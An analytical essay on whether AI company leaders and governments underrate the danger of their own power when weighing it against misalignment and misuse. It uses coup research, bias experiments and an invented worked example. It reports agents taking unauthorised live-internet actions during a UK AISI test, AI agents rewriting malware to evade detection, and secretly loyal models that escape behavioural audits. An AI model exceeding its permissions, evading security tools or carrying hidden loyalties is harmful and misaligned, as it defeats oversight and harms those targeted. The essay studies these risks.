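# Self-serving bias in how AI developers and governments weigh the risk of concentrated power

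## Three risks of advanced AI and the choices that trade one against another

Self-serving bias is an honest error of judgement that favours the person making it. It matters in AI policy because several measures that could make advanced AI safer also give more power to the company or government that adopts them. The people who run those companies and governments help weigh the danger of their own power against the dangers the measures would prevent. If their judgement is biased, they could take too much control while believing that they had chosen safety.

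### Misalignment, misuse and power concentration

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents using several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The larger fear is that a far more capable system could be impossible to contain and take control away from people altogether.

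Misuse means using AI to cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that used the company's Claude models in operations against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic links the group to the Russian state. The targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, included ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer caught it.

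Power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over others, with no effective check on it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, divide the extreme form into three parts: an actor acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches the arrangement so deeply that nobody can contest or reverse it. A company does not meet that definition just by being very rich. Some researchers use a broader category. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, combines centralised power with an unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

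AI has not yet led to an extreme concentration of power, so any example must be hypothetical. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published several in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In one, a government centralises AI development on national security grounds and restricts the most dangerous capabilities, but the president and a few officials keep access to the best hacking tools. Meanwhile, the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature resists the president, he hacks the robots, imposes martial law and dissolves the legislature. Sensible people propose both centralising development and restricting dangerous capabilities as safety measures.

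Solving misalignment would not remove the risk of concentrated power. Davidson, quoted in the LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration*, compares two threats: a misaligned superhuman AI that seizes power for itself, and a superhuman AI that seizes power for the small group controlling it. An AI that reliably does what its operators want makes the second kind of takeover easier. Power concentration is closer to misuse, and the two overlap when a state uses AI to track dissidents. But safeguards against misuse are mostly designed to stop outsiders, and the person seeking power may be in charge of the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges this danger from insiders in its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. In passages reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), the company counts an illegitimate seizure of power by its own employees, or by Anthropic itself, among the most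 catastrophic outcomes.

### How AI could concentrate power

Dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out instructions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups succeed. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so the plotters capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. If no one contradicts them, the other officers go along and the coup succeeds. Ten soldiers were enough to carry out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Announcing victory this way almost never works in mature democracies, because soldiers expect one another to stand by the constitution.

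The first of three risk factors that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which would remove that obstacle. Robots could replace soldiers, and AI systems could replace officials. Their designers need not intend a coup. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power looks threatening, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Davidson thinks current law might well permit military robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief.

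AI systems can refuse too, if their developers train them to. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 23.6% of the requests in which the user would take power from another party. The rate was 13.8% when the loser was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. Individual models' average refusal rates across the power-related requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%. The requests covered offices, markets and fiction as well as government, and specified no means of gaining power, so the results don't show how often models would help with a coup. Still, they suggest that refusal depends heavily on which model is used. A model's refusals come from a training process that one company controls, rather than from thousands of people, as in an army.

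The second risk factor is hidden loyalty. A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its users but advances the interests of one person or group. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about executives of AI companies. A chief executive whose AI systems already do the research could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successor, and eventually a secretly loyal generation would be running military equipment. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple hidden loyalties into openly available models, and that audits that examine only a model's behaviour from outside miss them.

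A milder episode shows how deference to an owner can arise. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about subjects such as the Middle East. *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* (The Journal) quotes the researcher Simon Willison, who reproduced the behaviour. *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Grok's written instructions contained nothing about following Musk. xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should agree with its maker, and the company changed the instructions. Anyone could see the searches, so the deference was hardly secret, and if xAI's account is right, it was not deliberate either.

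The third factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs reduce the number of companies that can compete, and the first company to automate AI research might gain a large lead over the rest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control more than two-thirds of global AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs. Within a company, fewer employees may be allowed unrestricted use of models as they become more dangerous, but a chief executive can demand an exemption by citing productivity, and a head of state can cite national security. The factors reinforce one another because anyone with such access could use it to plant hidden loyalties that outsiders lack the skill to find. All three factors require AI far more capable than what existed when the report appeared in April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty also require governments and armies to rely on it.

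80,000 Hours describes two more routes to concentrated power that need no coup, one of them economic. Governments now have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, because citizens pay taxes. That reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. A country or company with a monopoly on the best AI might even outgrow the rest of the world combined. 80,000 Hours concedes that it would have to start with more than half of world output, of which no company today earns even 1%, and stop its technology from spreading.

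The other route is through what people know. Secrecy, very fast progress, AI advisers that favour their makers and well-funded persuasion campaigns could leave most people unable to see what is happening or organise against it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a country where elections continue and voters grow richer while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment. The profile calls this the least studied of its routes. It bears directly on bias because it would weaken the judgement of the people best placed to object. Hadshar wrote the profile and co-wrote the coup report, so the two should not count as independent assessments.

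### Four choices

Concentrating power can reduce other risks. A sole developer has no competitors pressing it to skimp on safety, and terrorists will find it harder to misuse a model that only one organisation holds. Some measures avoid this conflict. Checking a model for hidden goals, for example, guards against both a misaligned AI and a scheming executive. But four kinds of choice require trading one risk against another.

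**Merging projects.** A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses an international version. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what humans can.) The fullest comparison of merged and separate projects is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race among Western companies, which might reduce the risk of misalignment, and it could make stolen models less likely to spread. But no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would face little commercial pressure to sell strong AI to everyone else. The people running the project and the government working with it would gain power.

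A merged project could have oversight and rules about sharing. The note objects that these would be policies that a government could reverse, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive. It is also unclear whether a merger would calm the race with China, which might centralise in response. The note tentatively concludes that merging would do net harm, but it puts the probability of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many other estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept most of the analysis and still favour the merger. The decision therefore depends a good deal on a probability that nobody can measure, and one of the people estimating it may be hoping to run the project.

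**Restricting access to strong models.** Keeping a dangerous model from the public makes misuse harder, but it gives an advantage to those who still have access: the developer's leaders, the officials they work with and any approved customers. Older debates about publishing research raised the same trade-off. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites Whittlestone and Ovadya, who argued that different ways of releasing work carry different risks of malicious use and of concentrated power. The coup report proposes giving more groups access without opening it to everyone. If several auditors, government bodies and legislators can use a dangerous capability under supervision, no one person monopolises it and terrorists still cannot reach it. The right level of access depends on the capability, with strategic advice shared widely and weapons design hardly at all.

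*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with modest budgets may eventually reach many of the same dangerous thresholds as better-funded ones. If they do, the protection and the advantage that a restriction creates are both temporary. Some advantages could persist, such as the ability to attack more targets at once. But wide diffusion has its own dangers, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe.

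**Licensing developers.** Under a licensing rule, a company would need official approval before training or releasing a model above some level of capability. Forethought's note on merging suggests approval by a central body as a way to govern several projects without combining them. The rule could stop a reckless developer, but it would also give the licensing authority a veto over an important industry. Established companies might benefit because they can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires. A leading company could also lobby for rules that hold back its competitors, an example of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. 80,000 Hours observes that closer government oversight may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

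The argument for racing a rival to powerful AI is that the more careful side should get there first. A large lead could even permit caution, because a country far ahead has time to pause when the technology becomes most dangerous. But the rival may speed up too, and a government that has justified its programme by the need to win will find it politically awkward to stop. Racing also leaves less time for work on misalignment, and the leading company and its government would gain power, possibly a great deal of it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government, but it also lists possibilities in which competitors soon catch up and not much happens.

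### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

Company leaders decide when to release a model and who may use unreleased ones, though boards can in principle overrule them. Ministries set export controls, buy AI for armies and government offices, and would probably issue any licences, either directly or through an agency. Merging projects would require a decision by a head of government. All of these people stand to gain or lose power or money depending on which risk they and others judge to be greater. A chief executive who ranks misuse above power concentration has a reason to keep the best model in-house, and a president who worries more about a foreign lead than about abuse of power at home has a reason to bring developers under state direction. Either may be right despite having a stake in the judgement.

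There is also a serious argument that self-interest would make leaders more afraid of concentrated power, so that their bias would be helpful. If a small group took control through AI, nearly everyone outside it would lose, including most people who are powerful now. Suppose that one of five leaders will take control, and each is equally likely to do so. Each then has a four-in-five chance of being ruled by someone else, so each should want firm limits on all five. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar appeal to the veil of ignorance, the philosophical device of choosing rules before knowing what position one will occupy. They argue that even the most powerful leaders, choosing this way, have good reason to support protections against a coup.

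This is the best reason to expect no problem, and it probably holds for people who think they are losing. It is weaker for leaders who are ahead, or believe they are, because the odds no longer look equal. Leaders also seldom choose between concentrated power and none. More often they compare holding the power themselves with leaving an opening for a rival, and fear of the rival becomes an argument for taking more. 80,000 Hours warns of a scramble in which people try to seize power first because they believe everyone else is consolidating it. A shared fear of domination therefore gives leaders much more reason to notice the danger of a competitor's power than of their own.

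## What counts as self-serving bias, and how a small one can reverse a decision

A leader who says a rival's power is more dangerous than their own may be biased, but they may also be lying, openly pursuing an interest, or right. Each explanation calls for a different response. Penalties for lying won't correct a sincere mistake, and an exercise to reduce bias won't help someone whose judgement is already sound. Telling these explanations apart requires a definition of bias strict enough that evidence could show a leader isn't biased.

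### A sincere error that leans one way

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, define a bias as a pattern of judgement that systematically departs from what some rule prescribes. A forecaster whose estimates are too high as often as they are too low is inaccurate but not biased. A bias is self-serving if the errors tend to favour the forecaster's interests. For AI risk, it is the gap between the probability an interested party sincerely assigns to a risk and the probability it would assign on the same information if it had nothing to gain.

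Nobody can observe the second probability, because that would require rerunning a chief executive's career without the company. Experimenters can approximate it by assigning the stake at random. Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident, randomly assigned one to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and rewarded accurate guesses of what a judge had awarded. In most pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiff expected a larger award than the defendant did. Because the roles were random, they must have caused the gap. A single pair could not have shown this, since two people can disagree about a lawsuit for many reasons.

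A sincere person can still be biased toward the convenient answer. According to Kunda (1990), in an influential review of research on motivated reasoning, people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach, but only if they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias in the lawsuits they studied to selective evaluation of information. If Kunda is right, bias should be larger where the evidence is weaker, and few things are harder to estimate from evidence than the chance that a future AI system escapes control. Her account also implies that a biased executive will have arguments, possibly good ones, so a good argument doesn't show that the person making it is unbiased.

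The economist Michael Thaler gives the idea a mathematical form. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, starts from Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person should learn. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the rule is a simple sum: the new belief equals the old belief plus the strength of the evidence. Thaler adds a third term:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × motive

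The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The motive is how much more the person would like the claim to be true than false, and φ is how susceptible the person is to that preference. The formula is Bayes' rule when φ is zero. When φ is above zero, the person reasons as if they had received an extra piece of evidence for the conclusion they prefer. In Thaler's model people distort their beliefs without any purpose, and they need not be better off for it.

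Money is only one possible motive. An executive may care more about being a good person than about the share price, and believing that their own power is harmless serves that wish. Not every stake produces a motive, either. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) uses Thaler's model to ask which questions set off motivated reasoning. The model allows for people who are generally susceptible to it but still reason like perfect Bayesians about a question that does not engage them. So showing that a company would profit from a belief is far from enough to show that the belief is biased.

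### Five things that look like bias

Outsiders mostly see actions, which are a poor guide to motive. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* calls people or groups "structurally power-seeking" if their actions tend to increase their power significantly, whatever their reasons. Its examples from the AI safety community include raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and keeping research or model weights private. The post grants that all of this may be right and well meant, but argues that an observer can't easily know how far to trust the stated reasons when self-interest would have led to the same actions.

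Strategic misrepresentation means saying something one does not believe in order to gain by it. A liar and a biased person can give the same speech about the threat a rival poses, but the liar's private forecasts will resemble those of someone with no stake, while the biased person's will match the speech. An investigator can therefore tell them apart by reading emails, budgets and board minutes, or by rewarding accuracy, as Babcock and colleagues did.

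Conduct is harder to interpret. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The page describes the AI companies' actions as remarkably out of step with such statements. The mismatch could reflect exaggeration, a sincere belief that someone worse would otherwise build the technology, or a bias that places the danger mainly in other people's laboratories. An expensive safeguard against the company's own leaders that no customer or regulator would ever notice would be more telling, because only someone who was sincerely worried would pay for it.

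A person can also see the risks accurately and want something different. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, draws this distinction about his own shares in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He accepts that equity could distort his judgement of safety, but adds that it could also leave his judgement intact while making the best outcome for a shareholder differ from the best outcome for the world. The second case would be an ordinary conflict of interest, which can be detected by asking for the forecast separately from the decision. If an executive gives the same probabilities as disinterested people and still picks the riskier course, the disagreement is about values. Likewise, an executive who sells the shares and then changes the recommendation, but not the forecast, was acting on a financial interest.

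People's own reports are weak evidence of whether they are biased. In the discussion below Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee with equity said they had never noticed its value as a consideration when arguing internally for commercially costly measures. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had reason to doubt the report, and said other pressures were much stronger: the social environment, a secure high-status job, the wish not to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of having inside knowledge. If the employee is right, paying staff in cash instead of equity would remove the visible conflict of interest but leave most of the bias.

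A selection effect is a pattern of belief that comes from who joins a group. People who trust themselves with AI are the ones who start AI companies. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes a similar sorting among people worried about superintelligence. Those who expect a race to end in disaster are more likely to work on stopping it, while those who think a little safety effort will probably suffice, or that a strong international slowdown is harder to achieve, are more likely to work on making the race go well. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark describes one of the resulting camps as people who think superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own company or country had better build it first. A firm staffed from that camp would be confident in itself even if nobody there had ever changed their mind.

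Selection can bias a group even when each member judges honestly. Suppose a thousand equally trustworthy people each estimate their own trustworthiness, with random errors in both directions, and only the fifty with the highest estimates start AI companies. As a group, these founders overrate themselves, even though no motive influenced their reasoning, because those who underrated themselves stayed out of the industry. An exercise to remove wishful thinking would not correct the error, because wishful thinking did not cause it.

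Dated records can separate selection from bias, because selection works on beliefs that people held before they had a stake. Carlsmith published many of his core views on AI before he joined Anthropic. As he was joining, he also wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person there, and that he expected to differ over how much to emphasise it relative to threats such as AI-powered authoritarianism. If his estimates later move towards those of his colleagues, selection cannot be the reason, but either motivated reasoning or good arguments could be. One person's change of view would prove little either way. A company could gather better evidence by recording every recruit's forecasts on the first day and again a year later, and comparing them with the forecasts of people who turned down the same job.

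Developers see unreleased models and confidential incident reports, and governments see intelligence, so an insider who seems too relaxed may simply know more. One could test this by showing the same material to people with no stake, bound to secrecy if necessary, and seeing whether their estimates move to match the insider's. The insider must not choose what they see. Private information should sometimes be unwelcome, so a well-informed party should occasionally become more worried about its own power. If the information reassures it every time, that is a reason to suspect bias.

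Honest disagreement is the hardest of the five to rule out. Thaler points out that two people who disagree today may have started from different beliefs or received their news from different sources, neither of which involves a distorted inference. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, explain why watching people react to new evidence often doesn't help. Someone who holds a belief because it is pleasant responds to news in much the same way as someone who holds it because of real earlier evidence. For example, an executive who has worked beside honest colleagues for ten years should be slower to believe an accusation against them than one against a rival, which may be perfectly rational even though it looks exactly like favouritism.

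Thaler avoided this by giving people messages from which a rational person could learn nothing. Each participant first gave a figure that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, on a question such as how crime had changed. A source that either always told the truth or always lied then told them that the real answer was above or below their figure. By the participant's own account, both kinds of source were equally likely to send either message, so the message gave no clue to which had sent it. Yet about 1,000 Americans rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. Researchers could put similar questions to AI executives, for instance about how often their own models and a competitor's fail the same safety test.

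Little and Nunnari test for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people learn facts, which should not affect a rational learner's final belief. In one experiment, people had to argue for or against a ballot proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading about the proposition, the people arguing for it were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than the people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. A parallel experiment, in which people judged propositions without arguing and learned which party's figures backed them, showed no such effect. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If so, the same may be true of company leaders and ministers, who also defend positions for a living. An AI company could run a version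 of the test by giving some reviewers the evidence before they learn whose model it concerns.

A third approach is to examine the reasoning itself. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which applies these ideas to AI systems that analyse data, distinguishes three claims, each needing more evidence than the last. Showing that framing matters only requires holding the numbers fixed and changing the story around them. Showing that people lean towards what they already believed also requires an independent measure of their earlier beliefs. Showing motivated reasoning requires a step-by-step record of the analysis, which can reveal whether the analyst searched further after an unwelcome result or used the same data differently depending on whether it was welcome. At an AI company, the relevant question would be whether staff rerun a test that would delay a launch more readily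 than one that clears it, which very few people outside the company could answer.

### Four errors, two of them in tension

The hypothesis about AI can now be exact. Compared with the estimates it would make on the same information without a stake, an interested party may:

- put the danger of its own power too low;
- put the danger of a rival's power too high;
- put the dangers of AI in general too high;
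- put the danger from its own models too low.

Exaggerating AI's dangers in general helps justify secrecy, restricted access and central control, while playing down the dangers of one's own models helps avoid delays in releasing them.

Those last two errors bias judgments of risk in opposite directions. A company's models are part of AI in general, so evidence that the technology is hard to control is evidence about them too. The party can hold both beliefs only by assuming that it is much more careful than everyone else, so that AI is dangerous mainly in the wrong hands. The hypothesis of self-serving bias fits both an alarmed chief executive and a relaxed one, which is a serious weakness, so the size of that assumed difference in care is more revealing than the overall level of alarm.

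We can test for self-serving bias once we specify the decision at stake. Suppose a company wants to build a powerful model. If it is biased, it should underestimate the general danger when the question is whether anyone should build one, because exaggerating the danger would work against it. When the question is who should build the model, it should judge its rivals reckless and itself safe. A biased party's estimates should therefore change with the question. If a company gave the same figures to a regulator considering a pause and to a ministry choosing a contractor, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

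Some leaders have spoken openly about their own power. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed discomfort at the concentration of power in the AI industry, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort...*. Such statements don't contradict the hypothesis, which is that leaders act on too low a probability of harm from that power.

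Developers might also underrate the danger of their own systems for reasons other than self-interest. People come to like things they encounter often, and engineers spend months with a model before release. Bornstein's meta-analysis of 208 experiments found this "mere-exposure effect" robust. Keil and colleagues documented that software teams that have invested heavily in a failing approach tend to invest more. A team with a powerful model that is hard to align might likewise keep patching it when it ought to start again. Langer's "illusion of control" is an expectation of personal success higher than the odds warrant, which could lead developers to underestimate the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

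Optimism bias, the tendency to think oneself less at risk than one's peers, can also make AI developers less careful than self-interest should make them. A misaligned AI could kill them along with everyone else, but people who underestimate their own chance of divorce or cancer can underestimate this risk too.

All of these errors can occur without a financial or political stake. They should appear in a salaried engineer with no shares, and even in an academic who has spent years on a system that will never earn anything. An investor who has never worked with the model has a stake but no familiarity with it. Comparing such investors with the engineers and academics would show how much of a company's confidence comes from its interests. The distinction matters for the remedy, because an engineer who gave up their shares would still be fond of the model.

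### An invented choice between one project and several

The example below and its figures are invented. A country must choose between a single central AI project and several competing ones. Three catastrophes are possible, all equally bad. At most one of them can happen, so the probability of a catastrophe is the sum of their three probabilities.

| Invented probability of catastrophe | One central project | Several projects |
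|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 6% | 10% |
| Misuse | 2% | 3% |
| Power concentration | 9% | 2% |
| Total | 17% | 15% |

The central project avoids some of the racing and is easier to guard, but it concentrates much more power. Having several projects is better by two percentage points.

A real comparison could easily be this close. Forethought tentatively prefers several projects but calls it very unclear whether centralising would do good or harm. Teams inside a merged project might still race one another, and separate companies might compete to look safer. Even the security advantage is uncertain, because a single project would be a more tempting target for thieves.

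Suppose the people choosing expect to run the central project. They accept every probability in the table but think their own rule would be less bad than the other catastrophes. If *w* is how bad they think it would be relative to those catastrophes, with 1 meaning equally bad, the central project scores 6 + 2 + 9*w*. The several projects still score 15, because the 2% there is the chance of somebody else's rule. The central project has the lower score if 8 + 9*w* is less than 15, which means *w* is below 7/9, or about 0.78. People who think their own rule would be three-quarters as bad as the other catastrophes would score the central project at 14.75 and choose it.

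Biased probability estimates can also flip the choice without any change in values. Suppose the same people underestimate the risk from their own power by some fraction *s* and overestimate every other figure in the table by the same fraction. The central project's total becomes 8(1 + *s*) + 9(1 − *s*), which is 17 − *s*, and the total for several projects becomes 15 + 15*s*. The central project looks better once 16*s* exceeds 2, which happens when *s* is above 12.5%.

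At that threshold the 9% has become about 7.9%, and the 10% has become 11.25%. No figure has moved by more than one and a quarter percentage points. Informed people disagree about such risks by far more than that, so an outside critic checking each estimate separately would find nothing to object to. The critic could see the error only by looking at the estimates together and noticing that every adjustment favors the same conclusion.

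In Thaler's formula, moving these probabilities by 12.5% takes an imaginary piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of between 1.13 and 1.16 to 1, depending on the probability. If 50% is the neutral answer in his experiment, party loyalty moved his participants' answers about as much as evidence with a ratio of 1.2 to 1. The distortion in the example is therefore of an ordinary size, but the comparison doesn't measure how biased AI executives are, because Thaler's participants were members of the public judging political facts.

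A smaller bias can reverse the decision if the would-be controllers also play down the danger from their own models. In the calculation above, they exaggerated every misalignment risk, including the central project's 6%. If they instead shade that figure down and leave the other adjustments unchanged, the central project's total becomes 17 − 13*s* and the threshold falls to one fourteenth, or about 7%. Exaggerating the dangers of AI in general and minimising those of one's own models have opposite effects on the decision whether to build, but both favour the central project when the question is who should build.

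Small errors of different kinds also add up. Someone who only counts their own rule as 10% less bad than the other outcomes still prefers several projects, as does someone who only shades the probabilities by 10%. Someone who does both chooses the central project, because they put it at 16.09% and several projects at 16.5%.

Such small biases don't change the decision when one option is much riskier than the other. If the central project carried a 17% risk of power concentration, making its total risk 25%, the shading would have to exceed about 42% to change the answer. Because small biases only reverse close decisions, the damage from any one mistake is limited. In the original example, the wrong choice raises the risk by two percentage points. That is still a large increase when the outcome is a catastrophe for a whole society, and a powerful actor makes many close decisions. Biased errors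 in those decisions would keep adding to the actor's power, whereas random errors would fall in both directions.

### The same error among those left out

Changing one number in the table makes centralising the better choice. If the central project's risk of power concentration is 6% instead of 9%, its total drops to 14%, compared with 15% for several projects.

Suppose instead that the people deciding are outsiders who would lose influence under a central project, who might be rival companies, opposition politicians or campaigners (their real arguments are discussed later). They shade both power-concentration figures up by *s* and everything else down by *s*. The central project then scores 8(1 − *s*) + 6(1 + *s*), or 14 − 2*s*, and several projects score 13(1 − *s*) + 2(1 + *s*), or 15 − 11*s*. The outsiders reject the central project once 9*s* exceeds 1, so shading of more than one ninth,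 about 11%, leads them to make the country less safe while sincerely believing that they are preventing a dictatorship. At that threshold, they have raised the central project's 6% to 6.7% and cut the 10% misalignment risk of several projects to 8.9%.

Each group could correctly point to the other's stake, but that would not show which group had the better answer. With the other figures fixed, the answer depends on whether the central project's risk of power concentration is above or below 7%. No existing method can distinguish a 6% risk from a 9% risk for an event that has never happened.

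### When one's own rule really is less bad

The example assumed that the three catastrophes are equally bad, and they may not be. A misaligned AI might kill everyone, while a human ruler would probably leave most people alive, and some rulers would leave them comfortable. On that view it is reasonable to count power concentration as less bad than misalignment, but the same reasoning applies to anyone's rule, including a rival's. The 2% under several projects then needs the same discount as the 9%, so the central project scores 8 + 9*w* and several projects score 13 + 2*w*. This lowers the threshold from 7/9 to 5/7, or about 0.71. Anyone who discounts their own rule heavily and a competitor's hardly at all needs a reason for the difference other than extinction being worse.

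Weighing one's own project differently from someone else's might reflect a real difference in character. Some leaders are more humane than others, and a decent official would be right to weigh their own project differently from a known tyrant's. A bolder argument is that complete and secure power would improve whoever held it. Much of the cruelty of past rulers came from fear of rivals or from squeezing wealth out of their subjects. A ruler whose AI systems made everyone rich, and whom nobody could overthrow, would have neither reason to be cruel. An honest AI adviser would also spare the ruler the flattery that led many dictators into disastrous mistakes.

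All of this is conjecture, since the situation has no precedent. The contest for such power might well reward ruthless people before the security of holding it had time to soften them. A ruler could ask the adviser for flattery, and if the ruler sincerely wanted something terrible, nobody would be in a position to object. Control by a group is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because the members would probably share many blind spots. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models what might happen if several people shared control, and assumes they differ about as much as two people picked at random from the world's population. It acknowledges that a small group that seized power would more likely be close-knit and similar in background, such as employees of one AI company.

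The claim that one's own rule is less bad also doesn't specify for whom. Almost anyone would prefer a world they had shaped, judged by their own standards, and they can hold that preference without error. But the claim that everyone else would be better off is factual and can be wrong. If five contenders are each sure that humanity would do best under them, at least four are wrong, because their claims are about the same humanity. Each has a stake in being the exception, and each will have found a plausible justification for believing it, since the need for one is Kunda's only limit on wishful thinking.

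The people who would live under the new arrangement are the proper judges of how bad it would be for them. The would-be rulers know their own intentions best, but intentions change and rulers have successors. Good intentions don't confer permission, either. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he also writes that no private company should be in a position to impose the risk of human extinction on everyone alive. The people affected could look at how the would-be rulers behaved when they last had unsupervised discretion, and whether they have ever accepted a limit that went against their interests. They have to look beforehand, because if they learn under the new ruler that the promise was false, they can't act on it.

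A would-be controller would do better to accept enforceable limits on its power than to ask for trust. Outsiders can inspect such limits far more easily than they can inspect a leader's character. In the original table, limits that cut the central project's risk of power concentration from 9% to below 7% would make that project the safer choice, with every catastrophe still counted as equally bad.

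## How having a stake distorts judgement, and which exercises reduce the distortion

Leaders would need fewer enforceable limits if they could correct their own judgement. Their ability to do so depends on how having a stake in an outcome changes what people believe, and on whether any exercise undoes the change. Much of the evidence comes from simulated lawsuits, because a lawsuit gives two people opposite interests in the same facts.

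### The motorcycle case

The best-known experiments use the motorcycle accident mentioned earlier, in which the injured motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000. Participants aren't told that a real judge who read the same file awarded $30,560. George Loewenstein and colleagues published the first version in 1993, and Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018) report its results in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics*. About 80 students on each side read identical papers. Those playing the plaintiff predicted an award of $38,953 on average, and those playing the defendant predicted $24,426. Their estimates of what a neutral person would call a fair settlement were even further apart, at $37,028 and $19,318.

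Each side's prediction was off by several thousand dollars in its own favour, but the midpoint of the two, about $31,700, was very close to the real award. No such averaging happens when a company's board decides whether the company should control a technology, because the people who would live under that control have no seat on the board.

After making their predictions, the students negotiated in pairs for up to 30 minutes. Every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied. In the 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, the two students' predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

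That pattern alone doesn't show that bias caused the failures, since stubborn people might both predict badly and bargain badly. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer addressed this problem in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by varying when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the file, while others learned it only after they had read the file, predicted the award and judged what was fair. According to Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the defendant started with $10, every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, and a prediction within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus.

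Babcock and colleagues found that participants who learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence showed no self-serving bias and settled more often. Everyone ended up with the same stake in winning, so the difference must have arisen during the reading. The experimenters proposed that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If that is right, a director who owns shares and abstains only from the final vote steps aside too late, because they have already read all the evidence as an owner.

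Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements again became rarer when people knew their side first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, because the results mostly point the same way and the biased weighing of legal arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlements. Many experiments have found that a stake shifts beliefs, which is the effect that matters for judging AI risks. There is less reason to be confident that this shift often makes negotiations fail.

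More information may not reduce the bias, because it also gives people more facts to choose from in support of their own side. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate a simulated wage dispute in which failing to agree led to a costly strike. The more biased the two sides were about what was fair, the longer the strikes lasted, and giving the negotiators more background information increased the bias.

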